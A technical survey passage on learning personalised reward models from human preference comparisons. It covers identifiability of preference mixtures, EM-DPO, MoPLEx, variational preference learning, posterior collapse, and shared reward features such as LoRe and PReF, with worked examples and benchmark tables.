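These conditions are hard to meet with language models. PRISM does not meet the third because its participants wrote their own prompts. A neural reward model is also not a weighted sum of features known in advance, and Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other reward models.

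Their abstract also says that pairs are insufficient however many each person judges, as long as the number is finite. The proof covers only one pair per person, and the broader claim appears to be too strong. When the same person judges two pairs, the probability of their combination of choices contains products of odd powers, such as x₁x₂, which supply the missing averages of β², β⁴ and so on. Two linked pairs per person should therefore be enough under the theorem's other conditions. A developer needs many more pairs to learn one person's weights, with at least as many different pairs as there are features.

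Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar result with different assumptions. They use no features but assume that people's rewards for a set of responses follow a joint normal distribution. Best-of-three choices can reveal the correlations between these rewards, but pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose A, B and C have the same average reward and spread. If the rewards are independent, each response wins a third of three-way choices. If people who like A almost always like B equally well, C wins nearly half and A and B win about a quarter each. Every pair splits 50–50 in both cases. However, a joint normal distribution has a single peak, so it describes two opposed groups poorly.

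### Finding a fixed number of groups

A developer can also assume that there are only a few groups and that each follows a simple formula. For rankings, the usual formula is the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best remaining response:

P(A > B > C) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, compare the Plackett–Luce model to drawing balls from a bag without replacement, where each ball's chance of being drawn next is proportional to its weight. If responses A, B and C have weights 6, 3 and 1, the chance of drawing A first is 60% and the chance of then drawing B is 75%, so the ranking A > B > C has probability 45%. With only two responses, the model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

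A mixture model with k groups adds up the groups' predictions according to their sizes:

P(record) = α₁P₁(record) + … + α_kP_k(record)

Here α₁ is the first group's share of the population and P₁ is the probability under that group's rewards.

Published results on these mixtures seem to conflict. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that unlinked pairs generically identify two Bradley–Terry groups if there are at least five items. Counting helps to explain the number five. Five items form ten pairs and so give ten win rates. Each group has four unknown rewards, since only differences matter, and the group sizes add one more unknown, for a total of nine. Four items give only six win rates for seven unknowns. (Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, so the proof needs algebraic geometry.)

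"Generically" means that exceptions exist but have zero volume among all possible rewards and group sizes. Two mirror-image groups of exactly equal size are one exception. A 51–49 split is not an exception in theory, but it is still a problem in practice. If the larger group chooses A over B 90% of the time and the smaller group does so 10% of the time, A wins 50.8% of comparisons. Even distinguishing that from 50% would take about 16,000 comparisons of that pair.

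Zhao and colleagues (2016) prove that k Plackett–Luce groups are not identifiable from complete rankings of m items when m ≤ 2k − 1. At least two different mixtures then produce the same distribution of rankings, though other mixtures may still be unique. Their proof constructs such a pair from groups that value all items but one equally. Two groups are always identifiable with four or more items, and up to six groups are generically identifiable with eight items. An earlier analysis of an Irish election found four voting blocs from rankings of five candidates, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit equally well.

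| Result | Each person's data | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One pair | Rewards linear in features, any distribution of weights | Not identifiable |
| Fox and colleagues | One choice among three | The same, with the conditions above | Identifiable |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | One pair from at least five fixed items | Exactly two Bradley–Terry groups | Identifiable, with rare exceptions |
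| Zhao and colleagues (2016) | One ranking of all m items | k Plackett–Luce groups | Exceptions exist when m ≤ 2k − 1 |

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2k − 1 limit to the length of each ranking and gives an example where even three-way rankings cannot reveal the groups. Half the people rank A > B > C > D and half rank B > A > D > C. Swapping the last two responses in both rankings gives a different population with the same distribution of rankings for any three responses.

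In that example, nobody makes mistakes. Suppose instead that each group follows the Plackett–Luce model, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 from its first choice to its last. Response A then beats C 80.0% of the time in the first population and 77.8% in the second, so the populations differ even in unlinked pairs. This parametric assumption ties the rate of mistakes to the size of each preference, which lets a developer infer groups from small differences in win rates. But if real people's mistakes follow a slightly different formula, the developer may infer the wrong groups.

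### Fitting the groups

Expectation-maximisation, or EM, fits a mixture by alternating between guessing who belongs to each group and updating each group's model. Chidambaram and colleagues combine it with DPO in a method called EM-DPO, which trains one language model for each group:

1. Choose the number of groups and make one copy of the starting model for each. The copies need different starting assignments, or they would all learn the same thing. The researchers get these by clustering annotators with a standard method, K-means.
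2. For each annotator, multiply together the probabilities that a group's model gives to all their choices, then multiply by the group's size. Dividing by the total over all groups gives the probability that the annotator belongs to that group.
3. Set each group's size to the average of these membership probabilities.
4. Train each copy with DPO on everyone's choices, weighting each annotator by their probability of belonging to that group.
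5. Return to step 2. The experiments used five rounds.

Suppose two groups are equally large, and each of an annotator's choices has a probability of 70% under the first group's model and 40% under the second's. After one choice, the probability that the annotator belongs to the first group is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4) = 64%. After four such choices, it rises to 90%. Without annotator IDs, the method would have to treat the four choices as coming from four people, and the probability would stay at 64% for each.

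EM can settle on a poor solution, and it can't choose between groupings that explain the data equally well. To test the effect of a third response, the researchers simulated three personalities choosing phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The first two were exact opposites and made up 30% of people each. Everyone made one choice. The table gives pairwise accuracy:

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
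|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two responses | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three responses | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models with known groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third response improved the results for the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap between them and the models with known groups and plenty of data remained. A choice among three responses contains more information than a choice between two, so some improvement would be likely even without the identifiability problem.

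In a second test, simulated people from four countries each answered 32 opinion questions. EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO model. Accuracy rose 2.9 points for Britain, the smallest group, and fell 1.7 points for Indonesia. In both tests, the researchers picked the best of the fitted models for each group using that group's evaluation data, whereas a deployed system would have to infer which model suits a new user.

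MoPLEx runs EM on longer rankings, which it builds by having a base model generate extra responses to each prompt and placing them below everything the annotator ranked. In the example where A and B have weights of 6 and 3, adding a response with weight 1 changes the probability of the record from 6/9 to 6/10 × 3/4 = 45%. MoPLEx limits the extra computation by using a faster approximation of the scores.

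Li and colleagues prove that the extended mixture is identifiable under certain conditions, but the proof relies on knowing how often people would rank the generated responses highly, and nobody ranked those responses. The generated responses depend on the prompt and not on the annotator, so two populations that rank the original responses identically will still have identical data after the generated ones are added. Adding them may make fitting easier, but it can't supply the missing information about people.

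On UltraFeedback, where the "groups" were four criteria for ranking the same responses, MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right group, compared with 26.9% for EM-DPO. Its pairwise accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 59.3% for EM-DPO and 63.3% for the best single model. MoPLEx's accuracy fell to 70.7% without the generated responses and to 71.6% when Bradley–Terry replaced Plackett–Luce. Longer rankings therefore seem to account for less than half of its lead over EM-DPO.

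MoPLEx also assigned 57.1% of pairs in the Persona dataset to the correct demographic profile out of twelve. A single pair has only two possible outcomes, so if all twelve profiles were equally common and judged the same pairs, no method could exceed 2/12, or 17%. The prompts or responses probably differed between profiles and revealed the group, which would violate the third condition of the theorem above.

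### Learning the average reward

A developer who wants one model for everybody may need only the average reward of each response, without finding the groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that pooled choices cannot reveal which response has the higher average, but they assumed that people never make mistakes. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice formula, including Bradley–Terry.

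Two populations can choose A over B equally often but differ in which has the higher average reward. Suppose everyone in the first population chooses A 55% of the time, so its reward is 0.2 points higher than B's. In the second, three-quarters of people choose A 73% of the time and the rest choose it 1% of the time. A's reward is 1 point higher for the larger group, and B's is 4.6 points higher for the smaller one. A again wins 55% of comparisons, but B's average reward is 0.4 points higher.

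This is compatible with the result on two-group mixtures. Shirali and colleagues require an algorithm to beat chance by a fixed margin for every possible set of rewards, while generic identifiability allows exceptions and sets no limit on how much data the developer needs.

Two comparisons from each person allow a partial correction. A model trained on these linked comparisons predicts what would happen if the same person judged one pair twice. Let J₁ be the probability of choosing A both times, J₂ the probability of choosing A and then B, and Δ the average lead of A. The variance of that lead between people is approximately

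V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(Δ)²

The numerator is the variance in people's probability of choosing A. It is 0.16 if half choose A 90% of the time and half 10%, and zero if everyone is indifferent. The corrected version of DPO then predicts

P(A chosen over B) ≈ σ(Δ) + ½σ″(Δ)V

In the second population above, Δ is −0.4, so ordinary DPO would predict that A wins 40% of comparisons. With the true variance of 5.9, the corrected prediction is 54%, close to the actual 55%. The formula estimates V at only 1.7, which gives 44%. This may help explain why corrections stronger than the theoretical value worked better in the researchers' simulations.

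With a label from every type of person on every pair, a developer can learn the average exactly, at a price. If each type follows the Bradley–Terry model and d₁ to d_n are their leads for A, then

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(d₁ + … + d_n)

The exponent is n times the average lead, so training on unanimous pairs, with the reward difference multiplied by n, recovers the average. This method discards all other pairs. If four types were each indifferent, only 12.5% of pairs would be unanimous, and with ten types only 0.2% would be. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss that trains the language model directly can reliably find the best policy only if it discards every pair with disagreement.

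In a test on chatbot responses with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short or medium text, the unanimous-pair loss raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. However, the three labels for each pair were redrawn until all agreed, so the test does not show how the method performs on a fixed number of labels. Developers can avoid the trade-off by fitting a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using them to relabel the data. This uses every comparison but requires more training and storage.

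### Personalising from an anonymous crowd

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, try to personalise without annotator IDs in simulated driving and robot-control tasks. They represent each recorded behaviour as a list of numbers and subtract the rejected behaviour's list from the chosen one's. They then use principal component analysis to find a small set of shared directions in which these differences vary most. The method keeps both ends of each direction, such as faster and slower, and assumes that anyone's reward is roughly a weighted sum of them. A new user's answers to some comparisons set the weights.

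Kalra and colleagues' method avoids having to identify groups, but the crowd's choices contribute less than its name suggests. Reversing a choice only flips the sign of the difference between the two behaviours, and the analysis multiplies each difference by itself, which cancels the sign. The choices therefore affect the directions only through the average difference, which the analysis subtracts first. If two equal-sized groups have exactly opposite preferences, that average is zero, and the directions reflect how the behaviours vary rather than what people want. Kalra and colleagues report that their method predicts new users' preferences more accurately than an earlier method that uses annotator IDs, but it learns about each user from that person's own adaptation set.

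## Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden profile for each person

Variational preference learning (VPL) describes each person with a list of numbers, called z, instead of assigning them to a group, so two people can be alike in some ways and different in others. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Training determines what the numbers represent, so nobody has to name the groups or criteria in advance. VPL needs annotator IDs because it infers z from several comparisons by the same person.

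### From a few comparisons to a reward

For language, the method works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text.
2. An encoder combines the embeddings from a few of the person's comparisons and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in z.
3. The method draws a z from that distribution.
4. The reward model takes z and the embedding of a new response and outputs a score, r(response, z).

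The encoder outputs a distribution over profiles because a few comparisons can fit many profiles. This distribution should be wide after one comparison and narrow after many consistent ones.

Both parts train together on the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + β KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with z added. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution of z for this person, and p is the prior, the distribution of z before the person has made any comparisons. The prior is usually a standard normal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p, and the constant β sets the weight of that divergence in the loss. If z is a single number with mean μ and standard deviation s under q, its divergence from a standard normal is ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²). This is 0 when μ = 0 and s = 1, and 2.3 when μ = 2 and s = 0.5. The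 penalty discourages the encoder from memorising people's choices in very precise profiles.

On larger datasets, the encoder learned well only when Poddar and colleagues also repeated each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same person's other comparisons.

### Scaling rewards and choosing questions

The loss does not keep rewards on a similar scale for different people. The model might score three responses 1, 0 and −1 for one person and 10, 0 and −10 for another. If a developer trains a single system to serve both, the second person's rewards will dominate. VPL can replace each reward with a Borda count for that person alone, the average of σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z)) over a set of other responses b. The top response then scores 0.81 for the first person and 1.00 for the second. This scaling improved success rates when Poddar and colleagues trained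 simulated robots, but they did not test it in their language experiments because those stopped at the reward model.

The encoder's distribution can also help a developer decide what to ask a new person. VPL looks for the set of comparisons with the highest mutual information between the answers and z, which is how much the answers should reduce uncertainty about z. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of people. A question that both would answer identically provides no information about which kind a person is. If one kind would choose A 90% of the time and the other 10%, the answer provides 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to tell them apart. VPL does this search once, after training, by scoring many random sets, so every new person gets the same questions. In the robot simulations, these questions worked as well as random sets twice as large.

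### Turning ratings into people

All of VPL's language experiments used simulated people because, as Poddar and colleagues explain, realistic preference data from diverse users did not yet exist at scale. Their simplest dataset, Pets, has two kinds of people who both like birds most and rabbits least but disagree about whether cats are better than dogs.

For a harder test, they used UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated responses on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. They simulated one person for each criterion, who always picks the response rated higher on it. If response A has 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and B has 4 and 5, the helpfulness person picks A and the honesty person picks B.

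UF-P-2 contains the helpfulness and honesty people. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two agreed or had no preference, which left about 4,000 of 64,000 pairs. UF-P-4 contains all four people and excludes only the pairs on which all four agreed, plus each person's ties. That left about 7,500 pairs per person. The model saw up to eight of a person's comparisons before predicting a new one. The table gives pairwise accuracy:

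| Method | Pets, cats against dogs (GPT-2) | UF-P-2 (GPT-2) | UF-P-4 (GPT-2) | UF-P-2 (Llama-2-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| Distributional preference learning | 70.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| VPL | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% | 76.4% |

The pooled model scored 50% on UF-P-2 because the dataset keeps only pairs on which the two people disagree. This filtering makes disagreement look far more common than it was, since the two had agreed or tied on about 94% of the original pairs. On UF-P-4, a model trained on the honesty person alone scored 77%, so VPL's 61.5% for all four people could probably be improved considerably.

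The test is also easier than predicting the preferences of someone new. It uses the same two or four people as training, so the encoder only has to identify which of them gave the example comparisons. Those comparisons came from a fixed pool of 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama, so the encoder could memorise how each person answers them. However, VPL still beat the pooled model when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of the example answers.

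They also set β to zero for UltraFeedback, which removes the penalty. Without it, nothing in training keeps the encoder's distributions wide. The results therefore support inferring z from comparisons, but they are weak evidence for the variational part of the method or for treating the spread as a measure of uncertainty.

### When the reward model ignores z

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often suffers from posterior collapse. When this happens, the encoder gives everyone the same distribution, the reward model ignores z, and VPL becomes a pooled reward model.

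Collapse can start early in training, when z is mostly noise. The reward model can already predict many choices from the prompt and responses, so it learns to give z little weight. The encoder then gets almost no signal about how to improve z, so the penalty moves every profile to the prior.

A large β can make collapse the solution with the lowest loss. In the earlier 90/10 example, knowing a person's group lowers the average loss by 0.37. A divergence of 2.3 adds 2.3 to the loss if β is 1, which outweighs that gain, but only 0.23 if β is 0.1. However, Kim and Kim also observed collapse with β at 3 × 10⁻⁷. Even a divergence of 1,000 would add only 0.0003 to the loss there, so the penalty for using z cannot be the main reason for the collapse.

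They measured collapse by counting active units, the numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably from person to person. On UF-P-4, VPL had none at any of three values of β, with either of two Llama models. On UF-P-2, it had up to 91% active units, yet its accuracy was 62.7%, against 62.6% for the pooled model. A z that varies between people may still be useless for predicting their choices. (Kim and Kim's UF-P-2 is about seven times larger than the original, and the pooled model's 62.6% shows that the two people do not disagree on every pair, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.)

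Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning or SPL, invents an opposite for every annotator by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all their comparisons. The encoder should give the two people means with opposite signs and the same spread. SPL therefore adds a term to the loss:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here μ is the list of means, ℓ the list of log-variances, cos the cosine similarity between two lists, and η a small weight. The first part equals 1 if the encoder ignores who chose what, because μ and μ_swap are then identical, and 0 if μ and μ_swap are exact opposites.

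SPL also reshapes the encoder's normal distribution into a more flexible one that can have several peaks, and it changes how z enters the reward model. With the larger Llama model, SPL reached 62.2% on UF-P-4, compared with 57.1% for VPL and 57.4% for the pooled model. On UF-P-2, it beat VPL by only one point. Adding only the swap term to VPL did not prevent collapse on UF-P-4 with the larger Llama model. The flexible distribution, which also uses the swapped comparisons, seems to matter more.

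Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, change the profile's role so that it sets the weights in a sum of reward functions that everyone shares. Each shared function has a normal distribution in the space of profiles, and it gets more weight the closer that distribution is to the person's own distribution. The prior is a mixture of the shared functions' distributions, so a person's profile can be near any of them and doesn't have to stay close to zero. Another term in the loss keeps the shared functions' distributions apart.

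The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution and multiplies these distributions, which gives more weight to the more certain ones. If one comparison gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, the result has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.8. One weakness is that the encoder computes each comparison's variance separately, so two comparisons that contradict each other reduce the profile's variance as much as two that agree.

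The method also moves its predicted probability closer to 50% when the shared functions give different leads for a pair. It divides the predicted lead by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the functions' leads under the person's weights. With a lead of 2 and a variance of 4, the predicted probability falls from 88% to 78%.

Lee and colleagues tested this method on PRISM, which has real annotators. Its pairwise accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model and 59.2% for VPL. Accuracy fell to 60.2% with a standard normal prior and to 58.2% without the term that keeps the shared distributions apart. The method's predicted probabilities were also better calibrated, with an average error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model.

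### Predicting straight from examples

A model can also predict preferences directly from a person's examples, without a separate distribution over z. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a second transformer to a language model and trains it on several groups of people. This transformer predicts a group's preferences from a few known ones, so it can adapt to a new group without retraining. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks based on human opinions. As Poddar and colleagues note, it predicts preferences over predetermined answers to a question, whereas VPL scores long responses.

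*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, May 2026) analyses when this approach can work. It assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ, and studies a very simple transformer. For each example, let d be the difference in features between the two responses and c be +1 or −1 depending on which one the person chose. The transformer averages c × d over the examples and multiplies the result by a learned matrix U to estimate θ.

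They prove that training finds a single best U, but that predictions for some people stay wrong even with unlimited examples. The average compresses large values of θ, and a fixed matrix can't correct this for everyone. With one feature and examples that differ by one point, the average is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for θ = 1 and 0.96 for θ = 4. If U is right for people with θ = 1, it gives 2.1 for someone whose true weight is 4, so the model predicts a probability of 89% when the true probability is 98%. With several features, this error can reverse a prediction. If the same person gives two other features weights of 1.5 each, they should prefer a response that is one point better on the first feature and one point worse on the other two, but the model would predict the opposite.

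They solve this by recording how long each choice takes. Under a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to the difference in reward, so the squashing disappears. The prediction error then shrinks towards zero for any θ, including those of people unlike the ones in the training data. But this guarantee also requires a growing number of annotators who share the same θ and answer the same questions, which is unrealistic for one new user. In a test on 42 people choosing between food gambles, using response times raised accuracy for new groups of participants from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples.

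Sun and colleagues' negative result reflects a limit of the simple transformer, though they attribute it to binary choices. In the same setting, ordinary logistic regression on a new person's choices would recover θ, given enough varied comparisons, because how often someone picks each response depends on how strongly they prefer it.

Larger models can fail in a different way. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, put four of a person's comparisons into the prompt of a reward model, then reversed the labels to imply the opposite preference. Of the predictions that had been correct, 86% stayed the same. The examples raised accuracy on UF-P-2's training data from about 50% to at least 97%, but accuracy on new pairs was only 52–53%. The models had apparently learned shortcuts from the text of the examples instead of what the person preferred.

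### Encoder or fitted parameters

The alternative to an encoder is to fit some parameters to each person's comparisons. An encoder should do better when a person has made very few comparisons and resembles people in the training data. If people who choose short recipes usually also choose short legal advice, an encoder can learn to infer the second preference from the first. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues' encoder beat the best competing method by the most, 1.9 points, when each new person supplied a single comparison. Encoders are also fast. Their encoder took 0.6 milliseconds per person, not counting the language model's processing, while methods that fit parameters took 83 to 114.

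Fitting parameters to each person should work better than using an encoder when the person has made many comparisons or has unusual preferences. An encoder trained only on UF-P-2's two people hasn't learned to represent someone who cares mostly about humour, and more comparisons from that person may not help. Parameters fitted to that person can keep improving with more comparisons, provided the model's features capture humour.

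An encoder can still do worse than other methods when each person has made few comparisons. When Wang and colleagues reran several methods on UF-P-2 with small models and four comparisons per person, VPL scored about 50%, while a method that fits parameters from a starting point learned across people scored about 70%. Their own method scored about 75%. It adds the difference between the chosen and rejected responses directly to some of the model's weights, so reversing the labels reverses the change. Both fitting methods also use what the model has learned from other people, which was supposed to be the encoder's advantage.

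*VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from survey answers, combines the two approaches. It starts with an encoder's estimate of each person's profile, then adjusts the mean of that estimate over 100 optimisation steps to fit the person's answers.

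## Reward features shared by everyone and weighted by each person

Fitting parameters to one person works best when there are few of them, because most people supply a few dozen comparisons at most. Barreto and colleagues therefore split the reward model in two. Everyone shares a large network that turns each response into a short list of numbers, called reward features, and each person has only a list of weights:

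r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩

Here φ(x, y) is the list of features for response y to prompt x, and w_h is person h's list of weights. The angle brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The earlier landlord example had the same form, with warmth and legal detail as the features. In this method the features are learned during training, so nobody has to choose them.

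Suppose there are two features, and response A has the values (2, 0) while response B has (0, 2). A person with weights (1, 0.5) gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, so they choose A 73% of the time. A person with weights (0.2, 1.2) gives A a reward of 0.4 and B a reward of 2.4, so they choose A 12% of the time.

### Training and adaptation

Barreto and colleagues replaced the final layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, with one output per feature. Training minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss over everyone's comparisons, and the annotator ID determines which weights to use. A comparison by annotator 017 therefore changes the shared features and 017's weights, but nobody else's.

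The developer has to choose the number of features. With too few, the model can't express how people differ. With too many, each annotator may in effect get a separate reward model, and the features will be of little use for modeling anyone new.

For an unseen annotator, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. Let Δ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The best weights minimise

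loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−⟨Δ, w⟩))

over the person's adaptation set. This is ordinary logistic regression. The loss is convex, which means that a search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Training the features and weights together has no such guarantee, because the model multiplies one by the other.

A single comparison still gives little information about a person's weights. If the person chooses A in the example, then Δ = (2, −2), and the probability of that choice depends only on the gap between the two weights. Weights of (1, 0.5) and (3, 2.5) both give 73%. Comparing two responses that differ on only one feature would help distinguish these two sets of weights.

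Ten comparisons are also too few to determine 32 weights. Many different sets of weights will usually explain all ten choices, and the loss keeps falling as those weights grow. Developers therefore need to penalise large weights or stop the fitting early.

### How many people, and how many comparisons from each

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a model's average loss in the training data can be from its expected loss over the whole population. Let m be the number of annotators and n the number of comparisons from each. For any one model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

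gap ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))]

where g = ln(2/δ) and the loss runs from 0 to 1. V_within is how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is how much people's average losses differ from each other.

Collecting more comparisons from each person reduces only the first of these terms. For large m, the bound is roughly √(2g(V_within / n + V_between) / m), so only more annotators can shrink the part that comes from differences between people. Here are the values for δ = 5%, with invented variances of 0.04 within people and 0.01 between them:

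| Annotators | Comparisons from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

The first three rows each use 10,000 comparisons in total. The bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a newly sampled person, and Barreto and colleagues recommend moving toward this where feasible.

Following this advice literally would make their own method fail. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the model can fit it by giving that annotator a large weight on any feature that favours the chosen response. The training loss can then fall almost to zero whatever the features are, so training can't determine which features matter. This agrees with the earlier result that one comparison per person does not identify how weights are distributed.

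The bound can cover new people if the model includes the step of fitting the weights, so that it takes an adaptation set from each person and predicts that person's other comparisons. Every annotator must then supply an adaptation set and at least one more comparison. A more practical reading of the advice is to recruit as many people as possible while still collecting enough comparisons from each to fit their weights.

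The experiments don't show how many that is. In the standard setup, 60 simulated annotators made 192,000 training choices, about 3,200 each, far more than a typical annotator made in PRISM or Community Alignment. Accuracy on new people rose as the number of annotators went from 20 to 100, but the researchers lengthened training in proportion to keep the number of choices per annotator roughly constant. The test therefore shows the benefit of adding people and data together, not of spreading a fixed number of choices across more people.

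Distinguishing between people may require more data, because it widens the range of models that training can choose from. If everyone has the same preferences, a pooled reward model is the better choice.

### Tests on simulated people

The main experiments used prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, with 60,829 training examples and 985 test examples. Barreto and colleagues wrote 13 features that a program can compute exactly, such as a response's length, share of adverbs, alliteration, and number of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person liked or disliked each feature, which allowed 2¹³ = 8,192 different people. Each person always chose the response with the higher total. In the standard setup, each person had a 70% chance of liking each feature.

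The reward model did not receive the 13 features and had to learn its own, usually 32 of them. The researchers then adapted it to 500 people who were not in the training data:

| Comparisons from each new person | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The figure for 30 comparisons is uncertain by about eight points either way. A pooled reward model scored 62.6%, so personalising with five or fewer comparisons was worse than not personalising. The researchers note that many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain a handful of choices. A method could avoid much of this loss by keeping each person's weights close to the average person's until it has more evidence, as PEBS does with people's rating habits.

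With ten comparisons per person, none of the alternatives did much better than the pooled model. Refitting its final layer for each person scored 62.9%, and two nonlinear networks scored 55.4% and 52.4%. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, received the ten comparisons in their prompts and performed at about chance.

The researchers suspect that the language models did not use the examples and instead applied their own standard of quality, which depends little on adverbs or alliteration. They tested this with a simulated person who always chose the response that GPT-4 had rated more helpful. Gemini correctly predicted 63.4% of this person's choices with no examples and 62.0% with ten. Newer language models may make better use of examples.

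Barreto and colleagues conclude from the 62.9% result that features learned without annotator IDs can't capture how people differ. Another possible explanation for the result is that the pooled model's final layer has 1,024 weights per person, far too many to fit from ten comparisons.

They also compared reward features with variational preference learning on the four simulated people of UF-P-4, and the methods scored 61.61% and 61.49% respectively. These scores don't show which method is better, because the two tests drew their adaptation sets differently and the 61.49% came from GPT-2, a much smaller model than Gemma. Both tests also used people from the training data, so the comparison doesn't cover adaptation to new people.

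To get closer to human preferences, the researchers used public reward models in place of people. They scored UltraFeedback responses with eight reward models and used the scores from ten that were already in the PersonalLLM dataset. They treated each reward model in turn as the new person, with 50 comparisons for adaptation, and used the others as annotators. Reward features matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.

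These preferences are more realistic than a preference for adverbs, because each reward model was trained on human choices. But each model averaged over many people, so individual differences may have been lost. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, and this selection favours personalisation.

The learned weights can also be used to choose among a language model's responses. Barreto and colleagues generated 40 responses to each test prompt. After 30 comparisons, the personalised and pooled models each picked one response for a simulated person. The personalised model's pick won more often, and its advantage grew with the number of responses available.

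### LoRe and PReF

Two other teams independently proposed nearly the same model in 2025. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) keeps an existing reward model fixed. That model represents each response as 4,096 numbers, and LoRe uses annotator IDs to learn a few weighted sums of those numbers as its features. This suggests that a model trained without IDs can contain enough information for personalisation, if training with IDs then finds a few useful weighted sums.

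LoRe requires each person's weights to be at least zero and add up to 1, so a personal reward is a weighted average of the shared features. In the earlier example, this keeps A's lead over B between −2 and 2, so the predicted probability that a person chooses A is always between 12% and 88%. Because weights can't be negative, the model can't represent someone as disliking a feature. If some people want short responses, one of the features has to reward brevity.

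*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) removes this restriction so that people can give negative weight to something others value. It proposes keeping the features and fitting weights for new annotators as a society's values change. This requires far fewer resources than retraining, but new weights can't represent a concern that the old features don't capture.

Bose and colleagues report 71.0% accuracy for unseen annotators on PRISM with fewer than four comparisons per person, compared with 61.0% for a pooled model. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, and Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, later reran LoRe alongside their own methods. The table gives accuracy on unseen annotators. The Reddit rows use 40 of the people who compared summaries for OpenAI. Twenty are seen annotators with 100 comparisons each, and the other 20 are unseen, with 50 each.

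| Data | Who ran the test | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 68.6% |
| Reddit summaries | Xu and colleagues (*PerSPL*) | 64.3% | 68.4% |

On the Reddit data, LoRe's score varies by 2.4 points between papers and the pooled model's by 7.8, so much of LoRe's apparent advantage there depends on how well each team trained the pooled model. LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM disappeared when Cai and colleagues repeated the test, so it needs another replication before anyone relies on it.

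*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, a version that allows negative weights and penalises large ones. The penalty helps because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all the rewards unchanged, so the data alone can't determine the scale of either. The features can also be mixed together, with the weights adjusted to compensate, without changing any prediction, so a single learned feature may not match a criterion people would recognise.

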